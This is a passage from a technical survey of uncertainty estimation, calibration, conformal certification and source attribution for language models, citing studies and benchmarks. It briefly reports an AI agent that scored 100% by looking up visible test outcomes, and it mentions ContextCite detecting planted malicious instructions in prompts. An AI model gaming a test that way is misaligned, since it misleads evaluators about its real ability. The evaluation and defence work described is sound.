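The grouping step requires a yes-or-no decision about every pair of answers. Graph scores avoid this by treating the answers as points in a network and giving each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. One score, Deg, is 1 minus the average similarity, including each answer's similarity to itself. In the Scottish example, with a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them, the average is (49 + 4 + 1)/100, so Deg is 0.46. Another score, EigV, uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the network. It acts as a continuous count of meanings and equals 3 here.

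The two approaches differ when answers partly agree. Suppose the tenth answer is "somewhere near Edinburgh", which is half similar to each of the first seven. Deg falls to 0.39, while semantic entropy stays at 0.80 if the software keeps the answer separate and drops to 0.50 if the software merges it with the seven.

### How the methods compare

Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods of estimating uncertainty in June 2026. They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and 164 programming problems (HumanEval), and ran most methods twice, once on models that gave only an answer and once on models that wrote out their reasoning first. They ranked the methods overall by combining seven measures, including AUROC and calibration error, across four open models.

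Deg and EigV ranked best both when the models only gave answers and when they also wrote out their reasoning. Sequence probability came next for answers alone but fell ten places with reasoning, while semantic entropy rose six. Reasoning adds many tokens whose probabilities have little to do with whether the answer is right. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. BSDetector combines agreement between samples with the model's own judgement.

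| Method | Trivia | Arithmetic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Self-check | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Deg | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| BSDetector | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.45 |

On trivia, measuring agreement between samples is clearly worth the extra computation. On programming problems, every method in the table is close to chance, given uncertainties of about 0.05 on each figure. This is probably because two programs can do the same thing with quite different code, and a model that compares sentences can't detect that they are equivalent. Running both programs on the same inputs would be a better test of whether they agree.

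Methods designed specifically for written-out reasoning ranked at the bottom. Another graph score, Ecc, had an AUROC of 0.19 on trivia, too far below 0.5 to be chance. This suggests the scores ran in the wrong direction; reversing them would give 0.81.

The overall ranks come from models with at most four billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The study also ran seven of the text-only methods on a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, without written-out reasoning. On trivia, none exceeded an AUROC of 0.58, and Deg reached 0.57. So an operator of a large model can't assume that the best method in the small-model ranking will find many of its errors. The experiments left out probes.

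Ou and colleagues found that larger models gave lower uncertainty estimates, and concluded that larger models tend to be better calibrated. But lower uncertainty improves calibration only if it matches the gain in accuracy, and the calibration results in their tables are mixed. On trivia with reasoning, EigV had a calibration error of 13% for both Qwen3 models, while the error for sequence probability rose from 28% with the smaller model to 44% with the larger.

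### Questions with known probabilities

An ordinary question has one correct answer, so an auditor can check a stated probability of 70% only by pooling it with many others. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead invented three small worlds in which they could calculate the correct probability for every case. The worlds cover peer review, company defaults and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. A computer draws the facts of each case, applies a fixed rule to get the outcome, and writes a memo that leaves out some of the facts. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden facts that fit the memo gives the exact answer. For one memo about a healthcare company in a contracting economy, the correct probability of default is 12.3%.

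In the leak world, the worker writes a file name of 16 random letters, but half the time it replaces the letter at a certain position with a secret letter. Suppose the memo narrows the secret to eight letters, and the letter at that position is one of them. That letter has a probability of 1/8 if the worker is leaking and 1/26 if it isn't, so the probability of a leak is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26), or about 76%.

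Dai and colleagues gave each of 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes and asked for probabilities on new cases. They scored each model by the KL divergence of its probabilities from the true ones, where zero is a perfect match. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Much cheaper "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing text, gave most of the best results for their price.

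More examples did not always help. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 improved the score of one decision model, Jev, from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna's probabilities were worse on average than always answering with the overall acceptance rate of 24%, which would score about 0.36 based on the published entropies.

Exact probabilities also make it possible to detect cheating. When Dai and colleagues let an AI agent see the test outcomes, it could score 100% by looking them up, which is more than any predictor could expect to score using only the memos. Its average accuracy against the true probabilities was below the best possible.

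These worlds test whether a model can estimate the chance of an event from a description and some examples. A poor score may only mean that the model did not infer an invented rule, such as how much weight the reviewers give to novelty. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can tell which of its own factual answers are wrong.

### Confidence on difficult exams

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 expert questions, asks models how confident they are in their answers. When it appeared in early 2025, its developers reported calibration errors above 70% for every model they tested. The errors were this high partly because the developers kept questions that leading models had failed, which made accuracy very low. A model that was right 5% of the time and usually claimed 85% confidence would have an error of about 80 points. As newer models answer more of the questions correctly,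 their calibration error can fall even if they are no better at recognising their mistakes, so it should be read alongside their accuracy.

### How training changes confidence

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text, which rewards accurate token probabilities. Developers then train them further on human feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after this second stage on part of a multiple-choice exam. The expected calibration error rose from 0.7% to 7.4%.

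Training that rewards right answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and these are the true chances that each is right. It is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time if it picks answers at random with those probabilities, but 70% of the time if it always picks A. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although the chance that A is right is still 70%. Agreement methods also miss this uncertainty, because all ten samples would then be A and the semantic entropy would be zero.

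The GPT-4 figures concern the probabilities of answer letters, not the confidence a model states in words. An operator with labelled cases might also correct much of the overconfidence with temperature scaling, if its degree is similar across questions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four right. The guesser wins 64 to 60. If the benchmark deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would lose 28 to 60.

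They propose stating the penalty in the test's instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses three points, so a guess gains points on average only if its chance of being right exceeds 75%. This removes the incentive to guess when confidence is below the threshold, but the model still needs a way to identify which of its answers are guesses.

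### RadLE 2.0

RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, already uses this kind of penalty, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Sixteen models and a panel of radiologists were given 200 cases. A model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

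The radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Someone who answered every case with full confidence would need to get about 75% right to match the radiologists and 69% right to match the model. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but it scored lower than Claude Fable 5. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much higher if they had answered fewer cases. Open models and models trained specifically for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

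If the scoring works as The Decoder describes, it has a weakness. A model that stakes *c* points on a diagnosis with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *c*(2*p* − 1). Whenever *p* is above one half, claiming maximum confidence gives the highest expected score, whether *p* is 55% or 99%. The score is therefore not a proper scoring rule. It tests whether a model can identify when to answer, which matters for passing cases to a radiologist, but it doesn't reward a model for distinguishing a probable diagnosis from a nearly certain one.

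The Decoder also reports that Meta nearly halved the rate at which its Muse Spark 1.1 model makes things up, because the model refuses more often. Muse Spark was the best of the 16 at handing a case to a person when it should. An auditor who compares the error rates of two versions also needs their answer rates.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can include confidence in the training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence *q*, and subtract the Brier score from the usual point for a right answer. Because the Brier score is proper, a model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right does best by reporting *q* = *p*. Its expected reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The log score is also proper, but it could reward deliberate nonsense more than a real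 attempt. An answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would earn −0.31 on average, while nonsense with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Damani and colleagues found that their reward substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of question not used in training, while ordinary reward training made calibration worse.

The main objection to this reward is that it requires questions with checkable answers. Arithmetic and trivia questions have them, but many requests to language models, such as summarising a patient's history or advising on a contract, do not. SaySelf, another training method, partly avoids this requirement by taking its first examples of confidence from the disagreements among a model's own sampled answers. A model trained only on these examples would learn to report how consistent its answers are, so it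 would state high confidence in any mistake it makes every time. SaySelf therefore adds a second stage, described by Ou and colleagues, that penalises high confidence in wrong answers. This stage again requires knowing which answers are wrong.

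## Where uncertainty estimates fail for open-ended answers and agents

Most uncertainty estimates for generated text measure how much a model's answers vary, so they work only if the answers vary when the model lacks the relevant knowledge and stay consistent when it has that knowledge. This is often true for short factual questions but often not for open-ended requests. Further problems appear when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as web search.

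### Mistakes that a model repeats

Semantic entropy is zero whenever a model gives the same answer in every sample, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on English trivia questions and Chinese factual questions, and reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Its results imply a rate of about 44% for Qwen3-8B on the Chinese questions and about 14% for ERNIE-21B-A3B on the trivia.

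A stricter threshold can't remove unanimous wrong answers, because their entropy is already zero, the lowest possible value. If a quarter of a model's unanimous answers are wrong, an operator who accepts only unanimous answers still gets a 25% error rate.

Ma and colleagues propose a score based on logits, the raw scores from which a model's probabilities are calculated. Logits of 12 and 10 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, but so do logits of 4 and 2, so the probabilities don't show how high the logits are overall. Ma and colleagues argue that higher logits indicate more training on the subject, so they average the logits of the tokens in the model's answers. On questions where the model's answers all agreed, this score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. Over all questions, the score beat semantic entropy by about 3 to 6 points.

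That is a real gain, but the method would still miss most repeated errors. The link between logits and knowledge is also only empirical. Next-token training depends on the differences between logits, so it doesn't directly tie their overall level to what the model knows. An outside auditor who sees only the text can't use the method.

### Questions with several right answers

A model asked to name one part of the fire triangle can correctly say heat, fuel or oxygen. If ten samples include all three, semantic entropy is high even though every answer is right.

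Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why the spread of answers is informative when only one answer is right. They define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's distribution over meanings. With one right answer, this divergence is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, so the right answer can't have one either. If no answer exceeds 40%, the divergence is at least −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because the model may be sure of a wrong answer, but a model with a good average score can't often be sure of wrong answers.

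This link fails when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of one third each, which is an entropy of 1.10 nats. If all three answers are equally right, the model's probabilities are exactly right and the divergence is zero. If only one were right, the same probabilities would give a divergence of 1.10. No formula that uses only the model's probabilities can distinguish these cases, and Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers. Ensembles have the same problem. Three models that each put all their probability on a different answer disagree as much as possible, yet their average is exactly right in the first case.

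To test this, they estimated the true distribution by counting how often English Wikipedia connects each answer with the question. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna. They then measured how often each method ranked a question with a larger divergence above one with a smaller divergence. A score of 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over six open models.

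| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA) | Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probe (two layers) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The methods may still help find wrong answers despite these figures, because divergence doesn't measure correctness. A model that outputs "heat" every time is always right, but its divergence is large because it never outputs "fuel" or "oxygen".

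In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer, for which the model should ask for clarification. They counted any valid answer as right. To score the uncertainty estimates, they used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when rejecting the most uncertain answers works no better than rejecting at random, and 1 when it removes the errors in the best possible order.

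Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer and 0.43 on those with several. Stated confidence fell further, from 0.61 to 0.26. All 16 methods did worse on questions with several right answers but stayed well above chance. The spread of answers therefore still helps an operator find errors on such questions, though less than the usual benchmarks suggest.

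The best remedy depends on why the answers differ. If the question is vague, the system can look for ambiguity in the question itself. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has a model list possible clarifications of a question, group those with the same meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. For example, "When did *The Office* end?" could refer to the British or the American series. Earlier methods also answered each clarified question and compared the answers, but a model that knows only the American series may give its date both times, which hides the ambiguity. Skipping the answering step raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63, but cut the amount of generated text by a factor of 4 to 26.

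Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, train two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for the rest. A third model estimates the probability that a question is ambiguous, and that probability sets the weight of each predictor. They report gains of more than 10 points in the prediction rejection ratio for some uncertainty scores. The approach depends on recognising ambiguous questions, which is hard. With Llama-3.1-8B, no single signal detected them with an AUROC above 0.73 on AmbigQA or 0.60 on the two other datasets.

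Answers can also differ without conflicting. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but semantic entropy treats them as separate answers because the implication holds in only one direction. If half the samples give each, the entropy is 0.69. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, add the weight of a general answer to the more specific answers that imply it, which here reduces the entropy to zero. Their score can then as much as double if the specific answers contradict one another, as 1920, 1926 and 1929 would. They report an AUROC up to 7.1 points higher than semantic entropy's. But the rule can understate uncertainty. If nine samples are "the early 20th century" and one is "1926", the uncertainty is also zero, although the model gave that year only once.

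### Higher confidence on the harder question

Probabilities have to obey certain rules whether or not anyone knows the right answer. For example, a person should be at least as confident answering "Where was the director of this film born?" when the question also names the director, because otherwise they have to identify the director as well as the birthplace.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested this rule on pairs of easier and harder versions of questions from MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. For each question they sampled 16 answers, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Confidence was lower for the easier version on 31.0% of the questions. The main experiments used one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which also judged which answers matched.

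Stated confidence broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, but this was because the model nearly always gave figures close to 100%, which can hardly differ from each other. Although stated confidence looked more coherent than the sampling method, it was much worse at finding errors on a separate set of factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.83.

Matta and colleagues give two possible explanations for the 31%. The model's beliefs may be incoherent, or the frequency of its sampled answers may not represent its beliefs. They argue that either one is enough reason not to treat the result as a probability.

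Chance could also produce many of the violations. If the most common answer to each version has a true probability of 80%, and each version is sampled 16 times, the harder question would get the higher share about 41% of the time even if the model is perfectly coherent. Matta and colleagues found that another inconsistency, between different wordings of a question, grew when they took more samples. They treat this as evidence against chance, but it doesn't settle whether chance explains the violations in these pairs.

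The test also assumes that the model identifies the right director. If it wrongly attributes the film to a famous director, it may give high confidence for that person's birthplace and low confidence for that of the less famous person named in the easier version. The first answer would be wrong, but the two confidence figures would be consistent because they concern different people. The 31% is therefore good evidence that sampled frequencies can mislead an auditor, but weaker evidence that the model's beliefs are incoherent.

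Confidence in a two-step answer should equal the confidence in the first step times the confidence in the second step given the first. Telling a small Llama model to think step by step cut the average departure from this rule from 0.24 to 0.14, but hardly changed how sensitive its confidence was to the wording of a question. An auditor can measure that sensitivity without knowing any right answers, by rewording a question and comparing the two confidence scores.

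### When the marking is wrong too

To test an uncertainty estimate on generated text, researchers need to know which answers are right. People rarely read them all, so a program measures their overlap with a reference answer, or a second language model grades them. Grading mistakes and the uncertainty estimate sometimes depend on the same irrelevant feature, which can bias the results, whereas unrelated mistakes would only add noise.

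Answer length is the best-known example. Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, so it can seem to predict errors when the marking favours short answers. Santilli and colleagues (2025), cited in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), found that length distorts common evaluations in this way.

Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and 70 of each are right. An estimate that assigns high confidence to short answers and low confidence to long ones has an AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects 30 of the long right answers. The judge then marks 70 short answers and 40 long ones as right, and the AUROC of the same estimate rises to 0.65, which a developer could report as a modest success.

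According to Lin and colleagues, averaging over tokens reduces the effect of length on sequence probability but doesn't remove it. The choice of judge also matters. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose a judge from a different family than the models under test, so that it would be less likely to favour those models' answers. Matta and colleagues used one model both to answer and to judge in their main experiments, then repeated them on nine other models with the first model still as judge. An auditor can compute the AUROC of answer length alone and require any uncertainty estimate to beat it. The auditor can also mark a few hundred answers by hand to check whether the judge's mistakes depend on length.

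### Texts that mix true and false claims

A summary of a patient's history may contain 20 claims, two of them false. One score for the whole text doesn't show a doctor which two to check. Claim-level scoring splits the text into short statements and scores each one, for example by the share of newly sampled summaries that support it. If warfarin use appears in nine of ten new summaries but a penicillin allergy appears in only three, the allergy claim gets the lower score. It may still be true, because a summary can leave out a fact without contradicting it.

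Conformal factuality, the approach of Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), deletes low-scoring claims until the rest of the text meets an error target. It works much like split conformal prediction:

1. Collect a set of texts and have people mark every claim as true or false.
2. For each text, record the highest score of any false claim.
3. Choose a threshold from these scores by the rule of split conformal prediction. With 99 texts and an error target of 10%, it is the 90th smallest.
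4. In a new text, delete every claim whose score is not above the threshold.

If the new text is exchangeable with the marked ones, there is at least a 90% chance that its highest-scoring false claim scores at or below the threshold. On average, at least nine in ten texts will then contain no false claims.

Deleting low-scoring claims can remove true ones too. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and both false claims in the patient's summary score below it, along with eight true ones. The doctor gets ten true claims and loses eight others, perhaps including the allergy. Even an empty summary would meet the target. Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. The filter may keep "give the full dose" but delete "halve the dose in kidney failure", and this still counts as a success under the guarantee because the remaining claim was marked as true.

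Repeated mistakes can make the method useless. A false claim that appears in every sample gets the highest score, 1. If ten of the 99 marked texts contain such a claim, the threshold is 1 and the method deletes every claim. No lower threshold would meet the target with this score, because any threshold that removes those false claims also removes all the others.

### When conformal methods can certify an output

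Conformal risk control allows some errors but limits the average loss, where each output's loss usually ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). The system releases an output only if its confidence score reaches a threshold, chosen so that the average loss among released outputs stays below a target α. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) works out when this is possible.

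Let μ be the model's average loss on all inputs, *M* the largest possible loss and *p* the answer rate. Released outputs contribute at most α*p* to the average, and withheld ones at most *M*(1 − *p*), so μ ≤ α*p* + *M*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (*M* − α)

whenever the model's average loss exceeds the target. When *M* is 1 and every output is either right or wrong, this is Rabanser and Papernot's ceiling on selective prediction in another form.

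One of Kotte's tasks is to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. A model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss (μ) of 0.24, so an operator with a target of 0.10 must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.42, the minimum is 35.6%. On a set of open factual questions, the average loss over five models was 0.80, which raises the minimum to 78%. These minimums apply whatever confidence score the operator uses, and a poor score means withholding more. An operator can therefore estimate μ on a few hundred marked cases before investing in a certification method.

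The amount of calibration data also limits what can be certified. The simplest method adds a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*) to the observed loss, where *n* is the number of calibration outputs above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With 100 outputs and δ at 10%, the margin is 12 points, so the method can't certify a 10% target even if all 100 outputs are perfect. In that case, a method that accounts for the variance of the losses would add only 7 points and could certify the target.

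Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. At strict targets, up to a loss of 0.20, the simplest method certified 51 of them, the variance-based method 72, and a method based on a betting argument 80, or 11%. In many of the others, the model's average loss was well above the target, so meeting it would have required withholding many answers. Extracting data into a fixed format was much easier, with an average loss of only 0.03.

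A certificate also depends on the data staying similar. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another that was too hard for the target loss, the loss exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive, failed in the same 14 cases at every step size tested. Kotte attributes this to the method getting feedback only on the outputs it releases. The update rule may also be at fault, because as printed it lowers the threshold after large losses, which would release more outputs instead of fewer.

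A monitor that uses the loss of every output, including withheld ones, certified none of the 16 cases, which was correct. On data where the target was achievable, it still released 65% to 97% of outputs. Few operators could run it, because they would have to grade the outputs they had withheld.

### Confidence over many steps

An agent that books a trip or fixes a program makes many decisions, and later ones depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and it fails if either step fails. The task succeeds 90% of the time if the steps always fail together, 81% if they fail independently, and 80% if they never fail together. With ten steps at 95% each, the success rate can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Confidence scores for the separate steps can't show where in this range the agent's success rate falls.

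Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated confidence at each step isn't enough to determine how often the whole task succeeds. In their example, one coin flip decides whether each of two steps succeeds, so 50% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. If both steps succeed on heads, multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

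These ranges no longer apply if the agent can recover from a failure. If it can retry each step once, and the retry is an independent attempt, a step's 90% chance of success rises to 99%, and two such steps both succeed at least 98% of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration by the outcome of the whole task. Of the runs that reach a given step and receive 70% confidence there, 70% should eventually complete the task. This must hold at each step separately, because overconfidence at one step and underconfidence at another can cancel out when the steps are pooled.

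| Stage | Runs | Average confidence | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 1,000 | 70% | 800 (80%) |
| Step 40 | 500 | 70% | 250 (50%) |
| Pooled | 1,500 | 70% | 1,050 (70%) |

In this invented example, the pooled confidence looks perfectly calibrated, but by step 40 the agent is overconfident by 20 points. Operators also most need a warning during long runs, because the agent has had more time to do something irreversible.

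Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs. They recorded four models in three experiments with up to 50 steps and measured calibration at checkpoints. Pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. The baseline probably works because an agent that is still running after 40 steps is often stuck. Any vendor who claims that an agent can detect its own failures should have to show that it beats this baseline, just as an uncertainty estimate for single answers should have to beat one based on answer length.

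Conformal methods don't transfer easily to agents either, because each step depends on the earlier ones, so the steps are not exchangeable. A developer could treat each whole run as one case instead, but would then need many completed runs of the same kind of task.

Lin and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that computes a calibrated confidence score from features of the whole run and was tested on eight benchmarks. But a score computed at the end of a run comes too late to stop a bad action. Lin and colleagues argue that the more useful quantity is how much intervening now would improve the outcome. For example, two runs may both have a 40% chance of failure. In one, the agent has misread a search result and a reminder would fix it. In the other, it has already deleted the only copy of a file. A person should intervene in the first run, even though both have the same confidence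 score. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to estimate or test this quantity.

### Whether to keep the aleatoric–epistemic split

Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that even separate scores for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not be enough for agents. Aleatoric uncertainty is usually defined as irreducible, but an agent can often reduce it. Goloburda and colleagues, who cite that work, point out that a clarifying question can remove the ambiguity in a request. An agent can also call a tool again if it gets an unreliable result.

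The standard calculation also fails for a single language model, because it relies on disagreement between models. Lin and colleagues note that the formula then classifies all uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact.

The main argument for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is that they call for different responses. Nahum and colleagues argue that a system should ask the user about an ambiguous question but use a tool or hedge when it lacks knowledge. Some evidence also suggests that the two scores carry different information. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports that adding an epistemic score to an aleatoric one raised the AUROC for finding wrong answers from 0.60 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but gave no significant gain on TriviaQA.

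If we separate categories of uncertainty because they call for different responses, we can justify one category for each response. An agent can respond to uncertainty in more than two ways, so this reasoning supports more than two categories. Lin and colleagues keep the two older categories and add three.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | An instruction with several readings | Ask the user |
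| Missing knowledge | An outdated fact | Look it up or pass the case on |
| Tools | Contradictory search results | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Earlier steps | A misreading carried forward | Go back and replan |
| Other agents | Agents that agree because they share an error | Keep dissenting views or bring in an arbiter |

An operator can test whether such a label is useful by acting on it. If looking up the facts corrects 30% of the answers labelled "missing knowledge" and 5% of the rest, the agent can use the label to decide when to search. If the figures are 30% and 28%, the agent might as well search every time or choose at random.

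## How generated output is traced to its prompt, its sources and its reasoning

A feature attribution for a credit model divides the applicant's score among the input features, but a language model's answer has no such score to divide. Someone who asks where a sentence came from may want to know which part of the prompt led to it, which document supports it, which training data influenced it, or what reasoning produced it. These questions need different methods, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another.

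### Which part of the prompt mattered

Suppose a hospital gives a language model a patient's records and asks for a summary. The closest thing to a score is the sequence probability of the whole summary, but attributing that probability to the records could mislead. If removing a referral letter makes the sentence about allergies 20 times less likely and the sentence about diet 20 times more likely, the changes cancel out in the summary's probability. The letter would get an attribution of zero, although it affected both sentences. The probability also depends on the exact wording, as in the Edinburgh example.

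Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, therefore attribute one statement at a time. A statement can be any unbroken stretch of the answer. The number they attribute is the probability of its tokens, given the prompt and the answer up to that point. The method works as follows:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sources and compute the probability of the same statement again. Repeat this at least 32 times.
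3. Convert each probability *p* to ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], its logit, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the sources that were present. Each source's weight is its attribution score.

This method resembles LIME but uses sentences instead of patches of a photograph. The fit includes a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

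In a hypothetical case, a model reads a referral letter, a nurse's note and an insurance form, and writes that the patient is allergic to penicillin.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the statement | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, note and form | 95% | 3 |
| Note and form | 27% | −1 |
| Letter and form | 73% | 1 |
| Letter and note | 95% | 3 |
| Form only | 5% | −3 |

Without the penalty, the fit gives the letter a weight of 4, the note 2 and the form 0. These weights describe this case exactly, since removing both the letter and the note lowers the logit by 6, the sum of their weights.

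However, passages often repeat each other. Suppose either the letter or the note alone keeps the probability at 95%. Removing one passage at a time would then change nothing, and both would score zero. Random removal includes some prompts that lack both passages, so the fitted linear model gives each a weight of 3. This is a better answer but no longer an exact one, because the model predicts a probability of 18% when both are missing and the true figure is 5%.

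Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether removing the highest-scoring sources made the statement much less likely, and whether the sum of the scores predicted how the probability changed under new random removals. They tested two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included gradients and attention weights (numbers inside the model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token). Attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so a tool that uses attention to highlight parts of a prompt needs to be checked separately for each model.

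*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adapts the removal procedure to single tokens. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed to remove one source at a time, partly by running a smaller model in place of the one under study. Attributions were less faithful with smaller substitutes.

Context attribution can also help find malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document. In tests with two types of attack, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But some source ranks first even when nobody has attacked the prompt, so a person still has to read what the software flags.

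The method can understate a source's influence on later parts of a long answer, because it holds the earlier part fixed. If the summary already states that the patient is allergic to penicillin, the next sentence, "avoid amoxicillin", may stay likely even when the letter is removed from the prompt. The method then attributes little of that sentence to the letter, although the model would not have written it without the letter. An auditor also needs access to token probabilities to score a fixed text under altered prompts.

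### Which source supports the claim

A source can cause a statement without supporting it. If the referral letter describes a penicillin allergy in the patient's brother and the model assigns it to the patient, context attribution should point to the letter, while a search for supporting evidence should find nothing. A model can also produce a dosage from its training and attach a guideline that agrees with it. That citation is useful to a doctor, even if the model would have written the same dosage without it. A doctor mostly needs to know whether the source supports the statement, while a developer who wants to fix a mistake needs to know what caused it.

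Source attributions can improve uncertainty estimates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the sources that ContextCite had ranked highest for an answer, and asked the model whether those sources showed that the answer was correct. The probability it assigned to "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it was given all the documents.

Most products that cite sources aim to cite ones that support their statements. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often they succeed. They used software called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted them. Even for GPT-4o with web search,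 about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Doctors' independent assessments backed up the software's results.

An unsupported statement may still be true, so these are not error rates. The unsupported statements were also probably concentrated in some of GPT-4o's answers, unless the answers were very short. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but just over half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported.

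In a newer audit, *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked whether the cited works exist. They examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a clinical literature search tool, returned for 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. This is good evidence that invented references, a well-known fault of early chatbots, can become rare when a system retrieves real documents. The audit did not test whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims, and the GPT-4o results show that a model with web search can still cite sources that don't support what it says.

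The models that Wu and colleagues tested are now old, and newer assistants may do better. A hospital can estimate how often its own assistant makes unsupported statements by having a doctor check a random sample. If 10 of 100 statements lack support, the true rate is probably between about 5% and 18%.

### Which training data mattered

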